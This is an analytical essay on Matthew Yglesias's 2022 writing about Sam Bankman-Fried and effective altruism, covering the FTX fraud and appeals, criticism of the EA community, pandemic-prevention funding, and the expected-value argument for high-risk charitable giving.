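# Matthew Yglesias on effective altruism and AI safety after the FTX collapse

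## What Yglesias wrote about Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed

Matthew Yglesias is an American journalist who writes about politics and public policy in Slow Boring, a subscription newsletter on Substack. The Nation, a left-wing magazine critical of him, groups him with the "popularists", who want the Democratic Party to tone down social issues to appeal to moderate voters. In a May 2022 essay, he wrote that Sam Bankman-Fried, the young billionaire behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, sincerely intended to spend his fortune on the good of humanity. FTX went bankrupt six months later, and Yglesias wrote another essay to work out what he had missed. Effective altruism (EA) is central to both essays. The term refers both to the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers, and to the movement that has grown up around it.

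### Effective altruism and earning to give

In his May 2022 Slow Boring essay *Understanding Effective Altruism's move into politics*, Yglesias explained the movement with an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer made famous. If you saw a child drowning in a pond, you would jump in even if the water would ruin your nice shirt, because the child matters more than the shirt. Yet the money that people in rich countries spend on expensive shirts could save lives in poor countries, so Yglesias asks how anyone can keep buying the shirts in good conscience. The argument works only if a stranger far away has the same claim on you as the child in front of you. Yglesias mostly accepts this, but he is unwilling to ignore community ties altogether, so he also gives to causes in Washington, where he lives.

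Yglesias calls EA applied consequentialism, which is the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. He reports a standard objection, that a consequentialist should be willing to murder an innocent person and distribute the organs if that saves several others. He replies with an argument from Barbara Fried, a Stanford legal theorist and Bankman-Fried's mother, that such thought experiments assume a certainty about outcomes that policy choices almost never have. His example is a decision by the Washington transit agency, which had recently taken train drivers with lapsed certification off duty. This slightly lowered the chance of a crash, but it also made travel less convenient for some people and put more cars on the road. Any such decision trades some people's interests against others', and Yglesias concludes that if these trades are unavoidable, "we should just be consequentialists".

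But a person can accept that a transit agency must balance small risks across a city and still hold that some acts are off limits, such as killing a patient for organs or taking someone else's money. The distinction matters when we ask what a donor may do to raise the money.

Earning to give means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income. An idealistic graduate may do more good by joining a hedge fund and paying for other people's charitable work than by working for a charity. Yglesias learned about EA from a college acquaintance, Holden Karnofsky, who was doing roughly this with a colleague, Elie Hassenfeld. The two noticed that people gave little critical scrutiny to where they donated, so they founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar.

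The movement also includes longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key priority because so many people may live in it. They therefore worry about unlikely catastrophes that could end humanity. Yglesias himself was interested in asteroids and supervolcanoes, and he said he went back and forth about rogue AI. Bankman-Fried had put his money mainly into preventing pandemics.

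### FTX and its legal aftermath

Bankman-Fried built Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrencies on its own account. He later founded FTX, a Bahamas-based exchange where customers deposited money and traded with one another. It was once the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). While Bankman-Fried assured customers that their funds were safe, he was moving billions of dollars to Alameda and falsifying business records to hide the transfers. Press reports of dubious practices set off a cash crunch in November 2022, and FTX was bankrupt by 11 November. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, later put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

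A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud, embezzlement and conspiracy, according to The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026), and Kaplan sentenced him the next year to 25 years in prison. In April 2026 a federal judge denied him a new trial. He applied to President Trump for a pardon in June, the same week that the appeals court upheld his conviction, ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). Five days after that ruling, Senators Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, and Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, introduced a resolution against clemency, according to Grigera Naón's *Sam Bankman-Fried's pardon faces bipartisan pushback in Congress* (2026).

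Bankman-Fried's remaining legal hope is the Supreme Court. He has asked it to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial for this kind of fraud, and whether the Constitution permits the $11 billion forfeiture order against him, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. He filed the petition on 10 September 2026, and the government had until 16 November to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

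### The May 2022 essay

None of this was apparent when Yglesias wrote the May essay. It was prompted by a Democratic primary in Oregon the week before, which he called the most expensive open House primary in history. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won comfortably. Carrick Flynn, a political novice and longtime member of the EA community, came second. Both had the support of a super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit on an election so long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Bold PAC, which backs Hispanic House Democrats, spent millions on Salinas. Protect Our Future, which Bankman-Fried largely funded, spent far more on Flynn, about $12 million by Yglesias's figure. Flynn and Bankman-Fried had never met before the campaign.

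Flynn still came across as the "crypto candidate." Yglesias attributed this partly to his opponents' messaging, which he considered fair in politics, and partly to Flynn's reticence. The campaign talked about pandemic prevention, in which Flynn had a background, and hardly mentioned EA until the final weeks. Yglesias thought this was reasonable because EA was unfamiliar and sounded slightly odd, but that spending so much money was bound to make people wonder. He thought Bankman-Fried would have to persuade people that his agenda was what he said it was if he wanted his political spending to succeed.

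Yglesias then did some of the persuading himself by telling Bankman-Fried's life story. Bankman-Fried's mother is a leading consequentialist, and in college he blogged about utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism. While at MIT he went to a lecture by William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote the EA primer *Doing Good Better*, and the two had lunch. MacAskill was then urging idealistic students to go into finance and give the money away. Bankman-Fried took a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, and gave half his salary to animal welfare charities. He left to work briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had founded, and while there saw a way to profit from price differences between cryptocurrency markets. That led to Alameda and then FTX. By 2022 another effective altruist, Caroline Ellison, was helping to run Alameda.

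Yglesias argued that billionaires usually get rich first and take up philanthropy later, often for the sake of their reputation, whereas Bankman-Fried believed in effective altruism before he had any money to protect. He concluded that "the cryptocurrency businesses just exist to finance effective altruism" and that the political spending was not a front for crypto.

The story is decent evidence of motive, because giving away half his salary at Jane Street was a sacrifice, and Bankman-Fried made it years before he had a crypto exchange to lobby for. But it shows only that he held these ideals when he started out, not that they still guided what he did with a company worth billions. Yglesias needs that second claim to justify the word "just" in his conclusion. He also mentioned that Ellison had written publicly about how much weight Alameda put on EA values in hiring, but this was weak evidence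 even at the time, since he conceded in a footnote that the answer was "not that much".

Yglesias did warn that Bankman-Fried's sincerity might not reassure a reader who distrusted cryptocurrency, because somebody running an exchange to save humanity "might actually be more ruthless in his lobbying practices" than somebody who only wanted to get rich. He did not develop the point, and went on to say that Bankman-Fried was genuinely trying to get the world to invest in pandemic prevention, and was right to.

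Yglesias was open about his connections and described himself as less than an arm's-length observer. His newsletter, Slow Boring, gave 10 percent of its subscription revenue to a GiveWell fund, and his colleague Kate had worked at GiveWell. He was friendly with some of the people who handled Bankman-Fried's political work, but he had never met Bankman-Fried, and the newsletter took no money from EA sources.

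### The meeting and the shovel-seller

They did meet later that year, and Yglesias describes the meeting in Slow Boring's *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*, published in November 2022. They had mocktails and vegan snacks at a restaurant near his house and split the bill. Bankman-Fried proposed a new publication featuring writers he liked, including Yglesias, and was willing to pay him more than he already earned. Yglesias declined because he was content with his newsletter and, since the two agreed on so many issues, thought he could help those causes more by keeping his credibility and not taking the money. Bankman-Fried also talked about his unusual appetite for risk, which made Yglesias nervous for the people relying on Bankman-Fried's grants.

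Yglesias did not come away suspecting fraud, and he explains why by pointing to an interview Bankman-Fried gave the financial columnist Matt Levine. In it, Bankman-Fried seemed to concede that people mostly use crypto for scams and Ponzi schemes. This improved Levine's opinion of him, because Levine thought an exchange should be run by a trader who is a little cynical about the products rather than by a true believer. Yglesias had the same reaction. Crypto lobbyists in Washington constantly told him how wonderful crypto was, and he found them unconvincing, whereas Bankman-Fried told him only that a good crypto exchange was good business.

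Yglesias compared FTX's business to selling shovels in a gold rush, which can make money even if there is no gold. Bankman-Fried said he wanted FTX to become a platform for trading all sorts of securities, which would let him leave crypto behind. Looking back, Yglesias was reminded of Michael Corleone in *The Godfather* promising that the family would be legitimate in five years. He also saw that Bankman-Fried had been selectively candid, telling sophisticated people that he was no crypto fanatic while FTX marketed crypto to everyone else as a way to make money.

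The comparison has another flaw, which Yglesias does not spell out. A shovel-seller's dealings with a customer end with the sale, while an exchange keeps its customers' money. Bankman-Fried could be perfectly frank about the worth of cryptocurrencies without disclosing anything about what was happening to the deposits.

### The Nation's criticism, and what survived

The Nation called the two essays "quasi-apologies" in an article published shortly after the second. Its main complaint about the first was that Yglesias relied on biography. It called the point that Bankman-Fried's mother was a moral theorist "a thin argument", since having a parent who teaches ethics does not make anyone ethical. That is true, but Yglesias mentioned her in a longer list meant to show only what Bankman-Fried wanted to fund, not that he had good character.

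Bankman-Fried's own messages are more damaging. After the collapse, he told Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, that his calls for good regulation had been "just PR". When she asked whether "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front, he said yes, then added that this was not all of it, "but it's a lot". Messages he wrote after his ruin are poor evidence of what he had believed at 22, and it is unclear whether he meant his whole philosophy or only his talk of playing by the rules. Still, they make it hard to maintain that his businesses existed purely to fund good works. The Nation, which quotes the messages at length, goes further and says that by his own admission he spent money to gain power to fight regulation, but he does not say that in the messages it quotes.

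The Nation also called Yglesias incoherent over the 2020 election. In the November essay he wrote that no one person is responsible for a political result, and that without Bankman-Fried's money Donald Trump might still have been president. These statements are compatible, because in a very close race many separate contributions can each have been necessary. The Nation's better argument is that the election cost about $14 billion in all, so a donor who gave tens of millions supplied well under one percent of it.

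Yglesias's modest claim in May about Flynn's race has held up best of the claims he made that month. Bankman-Fried probably did care about pandemics, and the case against him never depended on his having faked it. Yglesias's larger claim, about what the companies were for, has not held up, because the appeals court, in the opinion that Neumeister quotes, found that Bankman-Fried used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" and spent customers' funds on real estate, investments and political contributions. So at least part of his political giving was other people's money. By November Yglesias was no longer prepared to vouch for Guarding Against Pandemics, the lobbying group that Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe ran.

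Yglesias's warning about lobbying looks more justified now than when he made it. The Nation cites reporting by The Lever, an investigative news site, that Bankman-Fried and FTX had helped launch a trade group that worked to weaken the Securities and Exchange Commission's authority over crypto and shift oversight to a smaller, less well-funded regulator. Yglesias had seen that people who believe their wealth will save humanity might use that belief to excuse underhanded conduct, but he applied the idea only to lobbying. The same belief could just as well excuse misusing customers' deposits, and he admitted in November that he had never seriously considered that Bankman-Fried "would just steal his clients' money".

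The fault in Yglesias's May essay is that it treated Bankman-Fried's sincerity about his causes as evidence that he was honest with his customers. What he wanted the money for tells you very little about where it was. It would be unfair, though, to blame a political columnist for failing to uncover falsified accounts that professional investors had also missed. The appeals judges faced a similar confusion when Bankman-Fried complained that the trial judge had kept out evidence that his investments were sound and would have made everyone whole in time. They replied, in the opinion that ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes, that the fraud was complete as soon as he moved the money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it. In May, Yglesias had named both FTX and Alameda and presented the path from one to the other as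 a sign of a consistent life, without asking what was passing between them.

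## The ideas Yglesias kept and the community he distrusted

After admitting that he had misjudged Bankman-Fried, Yglesias still accepted most of EA's claims but came to think worse of what he called the "EA community". He separated the two in his November essay in Slow Boring. The claims are about the world and what is worth doing in it, for example that cheap health programmes in poor countries save lives. The community consists of the organisations, leaders, conferences and social networks that have grown up around those claims.

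### The seven claims

Yglesias listed seven claims that he still found "very compelling":

1. Middle-class and richer people in developed countries are privileged by world standards, and could do tremendous good by giving somewhat more to charity.
2. A very large share of philanthropy goes to causes that nobody could describe as doing the most good for humanity. Asking donors to justify their choices even a little would unlock a lot of good.
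3. Giving cash directly to the world's poorest people looks like a good cause with room to grow, and several health and nutrition programmes seem to do even more with each extra dollar.
4. Regulations that cost fairly little could relieve a lot of animal suffering, and some lines of research might reduce it massively.
5. Better biotechnology is greatly increasing the risk of engineered pandemics, and we should do more to block that risk.
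6. AI is progressing very rapidly in the hands of companies that pay little attention to its risks, so we should promote workable regulation and more responsible research. (Yglesias marked this claim as more speculative.)
7. American political advocacy neglects some important policies, including building more housing, letting more people work across borders, and keeping the economy stable.

Some of these are easy to support. In Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), the journalist Dylan Matthews illustrated how little thought goes into large gifts with the $100 million that David Geffen spent on a private school for the children of UCLA professors. He also reported GiveWell's estimate that its recommendations to four health charities had saved about 159,000 lives since 2009. At a donor event in New York, GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said that it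 was funding only programmes it expected to do at least ten times as much good as cash transfers, or very roughly one life saved for every $5,000 (GiveWell 2023). He added that such figures sound more precise than they are, since GiveWell cannot really tell a programme eleven times as good as cash from one twelve times as good.

Yglesias thought his list was closer to the priorities of Open Philanthropy than to those of the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy, the EA-aligned funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The Future Fund was Bankman-Fried's longtermist grant-making fund, whose staff resigned when FTX collapsed. Most of the list concerns people and animals alive today, and the seventh claim matches programmes on housing, immigration and economic policy that Open Philanthropy ran. The Future Fund overlapped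 with the list mainly on pandemics and AI. Yglesias found longtermism "a little bit confused", and he also disliked how much of the fund's money went to building the EA community.

### How far the claims stand on their own

Yglesias argues on two grounds that the fraud gives nobody a reason to abandon EA's claims. First, EA existed before anyone had heard of Bankman-Fried, so he did not invent its claims to serve his business. Second, the character of the people who fund EA does not affect whether its claims are true, since a malaria net protects a child just as well if a crook paid for it.

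The first premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because an old claim can still be false, but it does counter the suspicion that the whole thing was a front for crypto lobbying. The second premise matters more. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023), relied on it a year later in *In defence of effective altruism*, on the academic blog Crooked Timber. He wrote that the worst kind of ad hominem argument is to conclude that an idea is bad because somebody bad asserts it. But he added in a footnote that ad hominem arguments are sometimes fair, because when someone presents evidence on a factual question, we need to ask whether we are getting all the facts or only those that suit them.

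That footnote is something of a problem for Yglesias, because hardly anyone who accepts his seven claims has checked them personally. At the GiveWell event he said that the GiveWell brand stood for "all these spreadsheets", which reassured him even when he had not read the research. So his confidence in the third claim depends partly on trusting an institution with deep roots in the movement. His distrust of the community was evidently selective, since he trusted an organisation that shows its working but was wary of the social scene around it.

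This is reasonable, but some of the claims depend on the community more than others. Researchers can give people cash and measure what happens, but they can't run a trial on the probability of an engineered pandemic. The public has to rely on a fairly small number of specialists for that, and Bankman-Fried had put millions into scientists and nonprofits working on the subject. His fraud is a reason to want people outside the movement to check the specialists' work, though it does not show that any of them were wrong.

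### The case against the community

Yglesias's most practical complaint was about spending on "community building", which means recruiting people to EA and bringing them together. He called the category "somewhat nebulous" and said it is hard to know what it accomplishes. A charity that hands out bed nets can count them and then look at malaria rates, but people who run a student recruitment programme have to guess what the students will do with their careers.

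His doubts also came from personal experience. He had donated to GiveWell's Top Charities Fund for years before he attended his first EA conference. The conference was fine, he wrote, but he left more certain that he would keep donating than that he would attend another, and FTX's collapse strengthened that feeling. Anyone who had found the scene obnoxious and marked by "an odd mix of arrogance and credulity" could feel vindicated.

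In a comment in *Matthew Yglesias's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Yglesias wrote that during the boom EA's leaders had treated the new money as a reason to rethink their whole strategy and not just approve more grants. He did not blame them for missing the wrongdoing at FTX, but he wrote that they seemed not to have taken account of Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk, which "should have been knowable". Some of them had repeated Bankman-Fried's reasoning about risk with approval, and this damaged Yglesias's opinion of their judgement more than anything else.

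Some insiders had also seen problems. Three months before the collapse, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer complained that Bankman-Fried had too much influence over the movement. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* quotes her objecting that effective altruists suddenly had to sit through his long interviews just because he was rich. About six months before the collapse, another insider, who was close to leaving EA, drafted a post called "Concerns about the Carrick Flynn campaign". Writing as abrahamrowe (2026) in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, this person recalled that the influx of money had lowered standards and degraded the community's norms, and regretted not having spoken up. These accounts are better evidence for Yglesias's charge than his own impression of one conference, though the second was written with hindsight.

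The complaint about community building persists. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. He notes that Manifund, an EA fundraising body, recently hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda who was convicted of fraud, for its administrative staff. The hire caused an uproar, but one administrative job is weak evidence of where the movement's money goes.

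Bankman-Fried fooled FTX's investors and Yglesias, who was not an insider, as well as effective altruists. Yglesias also acknowledged that EA's official and unofficial material stresses integrity and does not encourage scams. But unlike the others Bankman-Fried fooled, the community lent him its good name. MacAskill admitted as much in a statement quoted in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*. He wrote that Bankman-Fried and FTX had enjoyed goodwill partly through their association with ideas MacAskill had spent his career promoting, and "if that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed".

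### Pandemic prevention and the test of results

Effective altruists judge actions by their results rather than their intentions. Yglesias applied this test to Bankman-Fried, who may have convinced himself that he was acting for the greater good. Yglesias argued that Bankman-Fried, by betraying his clients, left many of his causes worse off than if he had never funded them. People working on farm animal welfare and health in poor countries also suffered from their association with him, although he had spent less on their work.

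His main example was Guarding Against Pandemics, Gabe Bankman-Fried's lobbying group, which Sam funded. According to The American Prospect, Gabe wanted the United States to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak. For Covid-19, that would have meant a vaccine by May 2020. Yglesias thought Congress should have provided the tens of billions of dollars the group asked for. When it did not, the group began seeking a smaller increase for BARDA, the federal agency that funds the development of vaccines and drugs for health emergencies. Yglesias now feared that the whole idea would become "radioactive". He also thought the country was more likely than ever to keep funding dangerous biological research and to under-invest in technologies that kill viruses.

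The group was already struggling before FTX failed, when the journalist Theodore Schleifer wrote in Puck that the brothers' push for $30 billion had "basically failed to date". The previous year's big spending bill had contained nothing close to that sum, and Senator Joe Manchin then blocked the bill. Gabe Bankman-Fried stepped down from the group in November 2022, according to InfluenceWatch.

Congress remained willing to fund pandemic preparedness, at least at first. In December 2022, the month after the essay, it raised BARDA's annual budget from $745 million to $950 million, and the same law created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. The increase was far less than $30 billion, but it was the kind the group had sought as a fallback.

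The prediction about dangerous research has also fared badly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more infectious or more deadly, until officials wrote a stricter policy. The prediction of under-investment looks better, if the technologies Yglesias had in mind include vaccines. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. But both decisions have a more obvious explanation than FTX. Ten experts whom Fortune interviewed largely agreed that the health establishment lost the public's trust by mishandling the start of the Covid pandemic. Bankman-Fried may have made the politics of pandemics a little worse, but his influence on later events is hard to find.

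The harm to organisations that relied on Bankman-Fried is much clearer. Matthews reported in Vox that dozens of worthwhile groups with no part in the crimes had lost funding and suffered serious damage to their reputations. The movement's finances as a whole survived. Six EA-aligned grantmakers gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, according to Pirate Wires, an outlet hostile to EA. GiveWell directed more than $518 million to charities in 2021 and more recently has reported directing $397 million in a year. This substantial drop does not show that the scandal drove donors away, because GiveWell's income also depends on the stock market and on the plans of a few very large funders.

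So Bankman-Fried fails when judged by results, mainly because he harmed his customers and the people who had built projects around his promises. Yglesias's larger claim, that Bankman-Fried set back whole causes, is plausible for 2022 but hard to establish for the years since.

### Whether effective altruism was to blame

Some of Yglesias's readers thought he was making too much of the connection. One commented under the essay that nobody judges charities by the virtue of their donors, since liberals happily attend shows at Lincoln Center in a building named for a Koch. But Lincoln Center had no part in the Kochs' choice of careers, whereas MacAskill had encouraged Bankman-Fried to go into finance, and the movement later held him up as an example.

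Quiggin was more careful, saying in the comments that he was defending the idea of effective altruism and not the movement, which puts him close to Yglesias. He thought that professionals with valuable skills should work for high pay and donate the money rather than volunteer in a soup kitchen, and that what poor people generally need most is money. Another commenter objected that this version of EA is banal, and that the movement retreats to it whenever someone attacks its stranger beliefs. The objection is partly fair to Quiggin, since few people oppose giving the poor what they most need, but it applies less to Yglesias because many people would reject some of the claims on his list, such as the claims that we should admit more foreign workers or spend charitable money on reducing the suffering of farm animals.

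In Vox, Matthews made a more serious accusation, although he considers himself an effective altruist and his section of Vox had accepted a $200,000 grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation. He blamed a "deeply immature and myopic" culture in which academic philosophers had too much influence, rather than earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism as such. Philosophers have professional reasons to follow an argument to a surprising conclusion, which is dangerous in a company even though it is harmless in a journal. Matthews thought it increasingly likely that Bankman-Fried committed misconduct because he believed in utilitarianism, and that his colleagues went along with it for the same reason.

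Matthews also described how little separated Bankman-Fried from his giving. People from the charitable and political network would pitch Matthews ideas and copy Bankman-Fried into the emails, which is not how most foundations work. If Bankman-Fried had handed his fortune to an independent foundation, Matthews argued, his fall would not have tainted the groups it supported. Matthews is right, and Open Philanthropy, which he praised as a more normal organisation, shows that EA money can work that way. But an independent foundation would not have protected FTX's customers, who needed better controls at the company itself.

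The claim that philosophy caused the fraud is harder to assess. MacAskill said that anyone who had misused customers' money had "entirely abandoned" EA's principles. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, whom Daily Nous quotes, thinks that utilitarians explain away every disaster like this by blaming misguided followers, and never ask whether something in utilitarian thinking leads people astray. Justin Weinberg, who edits the site, suggests that the version people take away from philosophy seminars may be crude, without the protections that philosophers have built into their theories. But he points out that other moral theories have crude followers too, and that nobody expects believers to give up God because of the Crusades.

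Bankman-Fried's confession that "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front does not settle the matter either way. The philosopher Eden Lin argued in a comment on Weinberg's post that Bankman-Fried was disowning only his earlier statement that one should not do unethical things for the greater good. On that reading he could have been a sincere utilitarian, which would help Matthews's case. Still, people with no philosophy commit fraud when they are desperate to cover losses. The most one can say is that a crude utilitarianism would have made it easier for Bankman-Fried to excuse what he did.

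Timothy Noah argues in The New Republic that EA carefully avoids causes that would offend billionaires, not that it caused the fraud. On the movement's forum he found five posts about economic inequality, 39 about blockchain technology and 205 about the welfare of wild animals. Bankman-Fried opposed a tax on billionaires and lived in the Bahamas, almost certainly to avoid American taxes, Noah thinks. Forum posts are a rough measure of a movement's priorities, and Noah admits that other philanthropies are just as reluctant to take on inequality. But Yglesias passes over a problem that Noah identifies, which is that a claim can be true and still be on the agenda because rich donors like it. None of Yglesias's seven claims calls for higher taxes on the rich, although the one about AI does call for regulating some very rich companies.

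Matthews responds to this sort of criticism by arguing that causes without corporate backing usually need wealthy donors. The Garland Fund, established by an heir to a banking fortune, helped create the legal campaign that won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling against school segregation. But he also cites the scholar Megan Ming Francis, who argues that the fund pushed the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, away from its fight against lynching.

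### What Yglesias has said about giving since

Yglesias's later conduct fits the distinction he drew. Two months after the essay, he published *A conversation with GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld* (2023). Hassenfeld said at the GiveWell event that by that December Yglesias's newsletter had directed more than $150,000 to GiveWell's recommendations. Yglesias told the audience there that he worried about drawing attention to foreign aid, because a loud public debate might lead politicians to cut it. In December 2026, his *How to be a good person while crushing our Substack enemies* cited estimates that the chaotic shutdown of American aid programmes had caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

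His main charitable effort is now an annual appeal for GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor households. In 2023 Slow Boring and its partners hoped to raise $75,000 for 87 families in one Rwandan village. Yglesias reported in *Give yourself the gift of doing things* (2025) that the 2025 appeal, which many Substack newsletters joined, raised $1,161,625. GiveDirectly has told him that nearly 2,000 donors, who have given a total of $1.24 million, named Slow Boring as their reason for giving.

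He also applied the distinction to people who worry about AI. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (2026), he agreed that those who took up the subject early are eccentric, but asked "So what?" and told sceptics to argue about the risk itself.

His choice of GiveDirectly is a little odd for someone who accepts the third claim on his list, that some health programmes do more good than cash. By the standard Hassenfeld described in 2023, GiveWell would have funded only programmes at least ten times as good as cash. Yglesias came close to explaining the choice in *One million dollars*, Slow Boring's 2025 appeal, where he advised building your thinking around ideas you are very confident in "rather than making high stakes bets on difficult puzzles". A reader can easily judge whether $1,100 makes a poor family in Rwanda better off, without trusting anyone's cost-effectiveness estimates.

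## Why Yglesias rejected betting a whole fortune for charity

Yglesias was troubled by the argument that people who plan to give their money away should take enormous risks with it. He thought this was reckless even if FTX was honest.

### Expected value and diminishing returns

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of $15 million, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $1.5 million. A risk-neutral person ranks gambles only by expected dollars, so they prefer this one to a certain $1 million, despite the 90% chance of getting nothing.

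Hardly anyone treats their own money this way, because a person's first million dollars improves their life far more than their fifteenth. Economists call this diminishing returns. In *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, the investment managers Haghani and White (2022) imagine an investment with a 1% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake and a 99% chance of paying nothing. They think most affluent people would invest between 0.1% and 1% of their wealth. A risk-neutral investor would invest everything, since each dollar returns $100 on average.

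Charity seems different because the money goes to other people, and many of them need help. The second child who sleeps under a malaria net benefits as much as the first. The blog post *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) quotes an article by 80,000 Hours, an EA careers advice organisation. The article argues that helping ten people is roughly ten times as good as helping one, so high-risk options can make more sense for a donor. The post also quotes a more careful passage from the EA Forum, saying that altruists should be "close to risk-neutral" because returns to altruistic effort diminish, but much more slowly than returns to personal spending. So Bankman-Fried was exaggerating an idea that the movement already taught.

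### A hundred donors and one billionaire

In April 2022, 80,000 Hours released a podcast interview with Bankman-Fried. Robert Wiblin, the host and the organisation's head of research, wrote in the introduction that if you could have $1 million to keep for yourself or a 10% chance of $15 million, you should play it safe. But if you could donate $1 billion for certain or have a 10% chance of donating $15 billion, he said, you should choose the option with the higher expected value and "swing for the fences". He called this a "totally rational but rarely seen high-risk approach to philanthropy".

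In his November essay in Slow Boring, Yglesias conceded that the logic works for smaller sums before he attacked the passage. Suppose 100 effective altruists who give to global health each have to choose between donating $1 million for certain and taking a 10% chance of donating $15 million. Together they would give $100 million if they all chose the certain donation and an expected $150 million if they all gambled, so he would want all of them to gamble.

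The gamble is also fairly safe for the charities if the bets are independent. The total falls below $100 million only if six or fewer of the 100 donors win, which happens about 12% of the time. The chance that all 100 lose is roughly one in 38,000.

A lone billionaire who takes the same gamble with a thousand times the money has a 90% chance of giving nothing. One commenter on the EA Forum objected that a donor this large never gets the expected value, because nobody has a hundred such donations to average over. That is true, but it is also true of each of the 100 smaller donors, who ends up with either nothing or $15 million. Their gambles are reasonable because charities can draw on the whole pool of donations. When one person supplies much of that pool, the amount charities receive depends heavily on whether his gamble succeeds.

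### The Probability Fairy

Yglesias thought the argument failed for billions of dollars, for two reasons. First, additional money has diminishing returns. A global health charity can treat more patients in more countries, but Bankman-Fried was mostly paying for research grants, community building and political advocacy, where good projects are scarcer. Second, instability is itself harmful. People do not want to join a project that may vanish without warning, and when one does vanish, much of the work already done is wasted.

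He illustrated both with a "Probability Fairy" who offers Bankman-Fried a double-or-nothing bet on his whole fortune, with a 50.00001% chance of winning. On $20 billion, roughly what 80,000 Hours said he was worth, the expected gain is $4,000. A risk-neutral donor would accept, despite an almost even chance of having to shut down everything he funded. Yglesias thought losing the money would do much more harm than doubling it would do good.

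Diminishing returns alone would make the bet a bad one, even if nobody knew the fortune existed. If other donors supply another $20 billion to the same causes, losing cuts the total from $40 billion to $20 billion, while winning raises it to $60 billion. The $20 billion lost would have paid for better projects than the $20 billion gained.

Losing the fortune would harm the people who depend on it even if each dollar did as much good as the last. A researcher who quits a job and moves house for a three-year grant is worse off if the grant ends after one year than if nobody had offered it. This objection applies more to a bet on a fortune that people already rely on than to Wiblin's example, in which the donor chooses between two sums he does not yet have.

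One commenter on the essay argued that only the second objection was sound, because the world probably has far more than $15 billion of need. But doubling a donor's money will not double the results if the donor already has more money than capable founders can use. Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that the biggest problem he expected in his philanthropy was finding people to carry out the projects he wanted to fund.

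In the same interview, Wiblin said that the MacArthur Foundation was quickly withdrawing its funding for nuclear security work, and that organisations and careers built on that money could "rot away". Bankman-Fried agreed and talked about providing bridge funding. But neither asked what would happen to Bankman-Fried's own grantees if one of his bets failed.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about effective altruism, had made the related argument that if only a few funders are willing to support a new charity, they should avoid risk, because a small organisation needs stable funding and can't quickly put a windfall to use. If there are many possible funders, each can take more risk, because a few of them will probably do well. By 2022 much of longtermist EA depended on a few funders. Wiblin introduced Bankman-Fried as the biggest single source of funding committed to EA and longtermist projects.

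### Wiblin's reply

On 25 November 2022, Wiblin (2022) replied in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* that he entirely agreed with Yglesias on the main points. He agreed that returns to money fall at large scales, and that they fall faster in small fields such as longtermism than in global poverty, especially when a donor is giving billions rather than millions. He also agreed about the harm of stranding people, which he thought might matter more than the exact rate at which returns fall.

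Yglesias said he had been trying to describe Bankman-Fried's views, not his own, and that calling the approach "totally rational" was "somewhere between an oversimplification and an error". In his own example, he would lean towards taking the certain $1 billion. He would still give up a certain $1 million for a 10% chance of $15 million, because $15 million spread over several years would add less than 1% to the funding of the fields he cares about.

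He added that even the 100 donors' bets may not be independent, because philanthropists mostly take risks by investing in businesses, which tend to do well or badly together. If all 100 had in effect made the same bet, for instance on cryptocurrency prices, the expected total would still be $150 million, but there would be a 90% chance that they gave nothing. So small donors also need some caution, unless their bets differ from everyone else's.

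### How fast returns have to fall

The gamble offers 50% more expected dollars, so whether diminishing returns favour the certain $1 billion depends on how fast returns fall and how much other people are giving. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of a field's total funding does the same amount of good. If other funders supply $5 billion, the certain $1 billion raises the total to $6 billion, about a quarter of a doubling. Winning the gamble would raise it to $20 billion, or two doublings, but a 10% chance of two doublings is worth only a fifth of one, so the certain money is better in this case.

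| Supplied by other funders | Expected doublings from a certain $1 billion | Expected doublings from a 10% chance of $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| $11.5 billion | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| $50 billion | 0.029 | 0.038 |

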